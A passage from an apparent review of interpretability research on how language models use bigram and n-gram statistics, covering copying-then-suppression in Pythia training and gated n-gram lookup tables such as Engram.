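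The best support comes from changing the plural nouns in the test questions to singular ones. The ungrammatical version of "Whose hats should Anna wear?" is "Whose should Anna wear hats?", which contains the ordinary sequence "wear hats". With a singular noun, the ungrammatical version contains the odd sequence "wear hat" instead. The model got the plural questions wrong but did well on the singular ones, as it would if it relied on neighbouring words.

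Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis quantitatively. Manna and colleagues already knew the model's preference in each category when they judged how well bigrams fit it, and they planned to check those judgments by building a bigram model from the same training text. Even a good match would not show that the model got stuck early, because misleading bigrams could keep contributing to its scores throughout training. Their OPT model was less accurate than all the models they compared it with, including a 5-gram model, so better-trained models may overcome many of these errors.

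### Copying first, suppression later

Early behaviors other than bigram prediction can also give way to later learning. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences like the one about Mary and John but compared only the two names as answers. John appears twice and Mary once, and Mary is the right answer. Early in training, Pythia models rank the repeated name higher. At step 2,000, Pythia 160M chose correctly in only 31.7% of cases, while guessing would give 50%. Its loss on ordinary text was still falling steadily. Accuracy also fell below 50% in nine other training runs of the same model.

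To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin identified attention heads that copied the repeated name into the prediction. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the preference moved towards the correct name in every model they tested. The copying didn't stand out in the overall output because, at step 2,000, the repeated name had an average probability of only 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%.

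In the finished model, another head lowers the repeated name's score. At step 2,000, this head directed less than 1% of its attention from the final token to the name's second occurrence. A thousand steps later, it directed 85% there, and the model was recovering. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The score difference between the correct and the repeated name rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. In Pythia 410M and 1B, the same operation moved the difference 68% and 41% of the way.

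As in the bigram case, a later computation counters an earlier one by changing the scores. But the early behavior here is copying from the prompt, which requires attention, so it isn't evidence about stored bigrams. The suppressing head also accounts for only part of the recovery. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output in the finished models, the models still chose the right name at least 78% of the time.

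### Models with a built-in n-gram table

Some recent models have a separate table for short token sequences, which gives another way to see how stored statistics and context combine. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such table, Engram, developed at DeepSeek. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as one model that uses Engram, and *NGM* (2026) describes a similar table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

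At each position, Engram looks up one entry for the last two tokens and another for the last three. The entries are learned vectors rather than next-token probabilities, and different sequences can share an entry. Even the two-token lookup uses more context than a bigram prediction, which depends only on the current token.

The model doesn't add every entry at full strength. It turns the entry into a key vector $k$, compares it with the residual stream vector $h$ and multiplies the entry's contribution by

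$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot\mathrm{norm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, norm rescales a vector and $d$ is its number of dimensions. When the entry fits the context, $g$ is close to 1. When the two disagree, $g$ moves towards 0 and the entry has little effect. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues show, the gate opens at the end of familiar sequences such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

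Cheng and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram in layers 2 and 15 of its 30 layers, and compared it with a model of the same size without Engram. Logit-lens predictions from the early layers were much closer to the final output in the Engram model than in the other model. Activations after the Engram model's fifth layer were most similar to those after about the twelfth layer of the other model. They conclude that with Engram, the early layers don't have to recognise common sequences, so later stages of processing can start earlier in the model.

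Both measurements have weaknesses. The logit lens can miss information in early layers, so part of the difference may arise because the table writes its information in a form the lens can decode. The comparison between layers used only the last tokens of named entities, which are the kind of sequence the table stores, so the shift might be smaller on other text.

The best position for the table gives some independent support for this. In a smaller model with 12 layers, a single table worked best in layer 2 and less well the deeper it was placed. It did worse in layer 1, according to Cheng and colleagues, because the gate needs at least one round of attention to determine whether an entry fits the context.

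Switching off the table in the trained 27-billion-parameter model reduced its scores on factual questions to 29% to 44% of their original values. Scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt, stayed at 81% to 93% of the original. The model had learned to rely on the table, so these losses don't show how well a model trained without one would do. The contrast still suggests that the table contributes mostly stored associations, while the rest of the model handles information in the prompt.

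In *MoME* (2026), a simpler table indexed by the last two tokens did better than an adapted version of Engram of about the same size, though each design was trained only once. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) uses actual counts. A lookup table gives the model the tokens that most often follow the current n-gram, and the model learns how much weight to give them. This cut the record time for training a small model to GPT-2's loss from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds.

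In another case, the trained models barely used the table. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) trained two models of about 3 and 10 billion parameters with tables based on Engram. By the end of the main training run, the average gate value was below 0.004 wherever the table fed into the models. Deleting the larger model's 1.77-billion-parameter table changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats.

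Vollmer suggests that the table was redundant because the first two layers already combine each token with the three before it, using short convolutions (weighted sums over neighbouring positions). Vollmer also blames noise from unrelated sequences that share an entry, but Engram's entries are shared in the same way. The difference between the gates may also matter. Vollmer's gate compares the residual stream with a fixed learned vector instead of the retrieved entry, so it can't reject a bad entry while accepting a good one in the same context.
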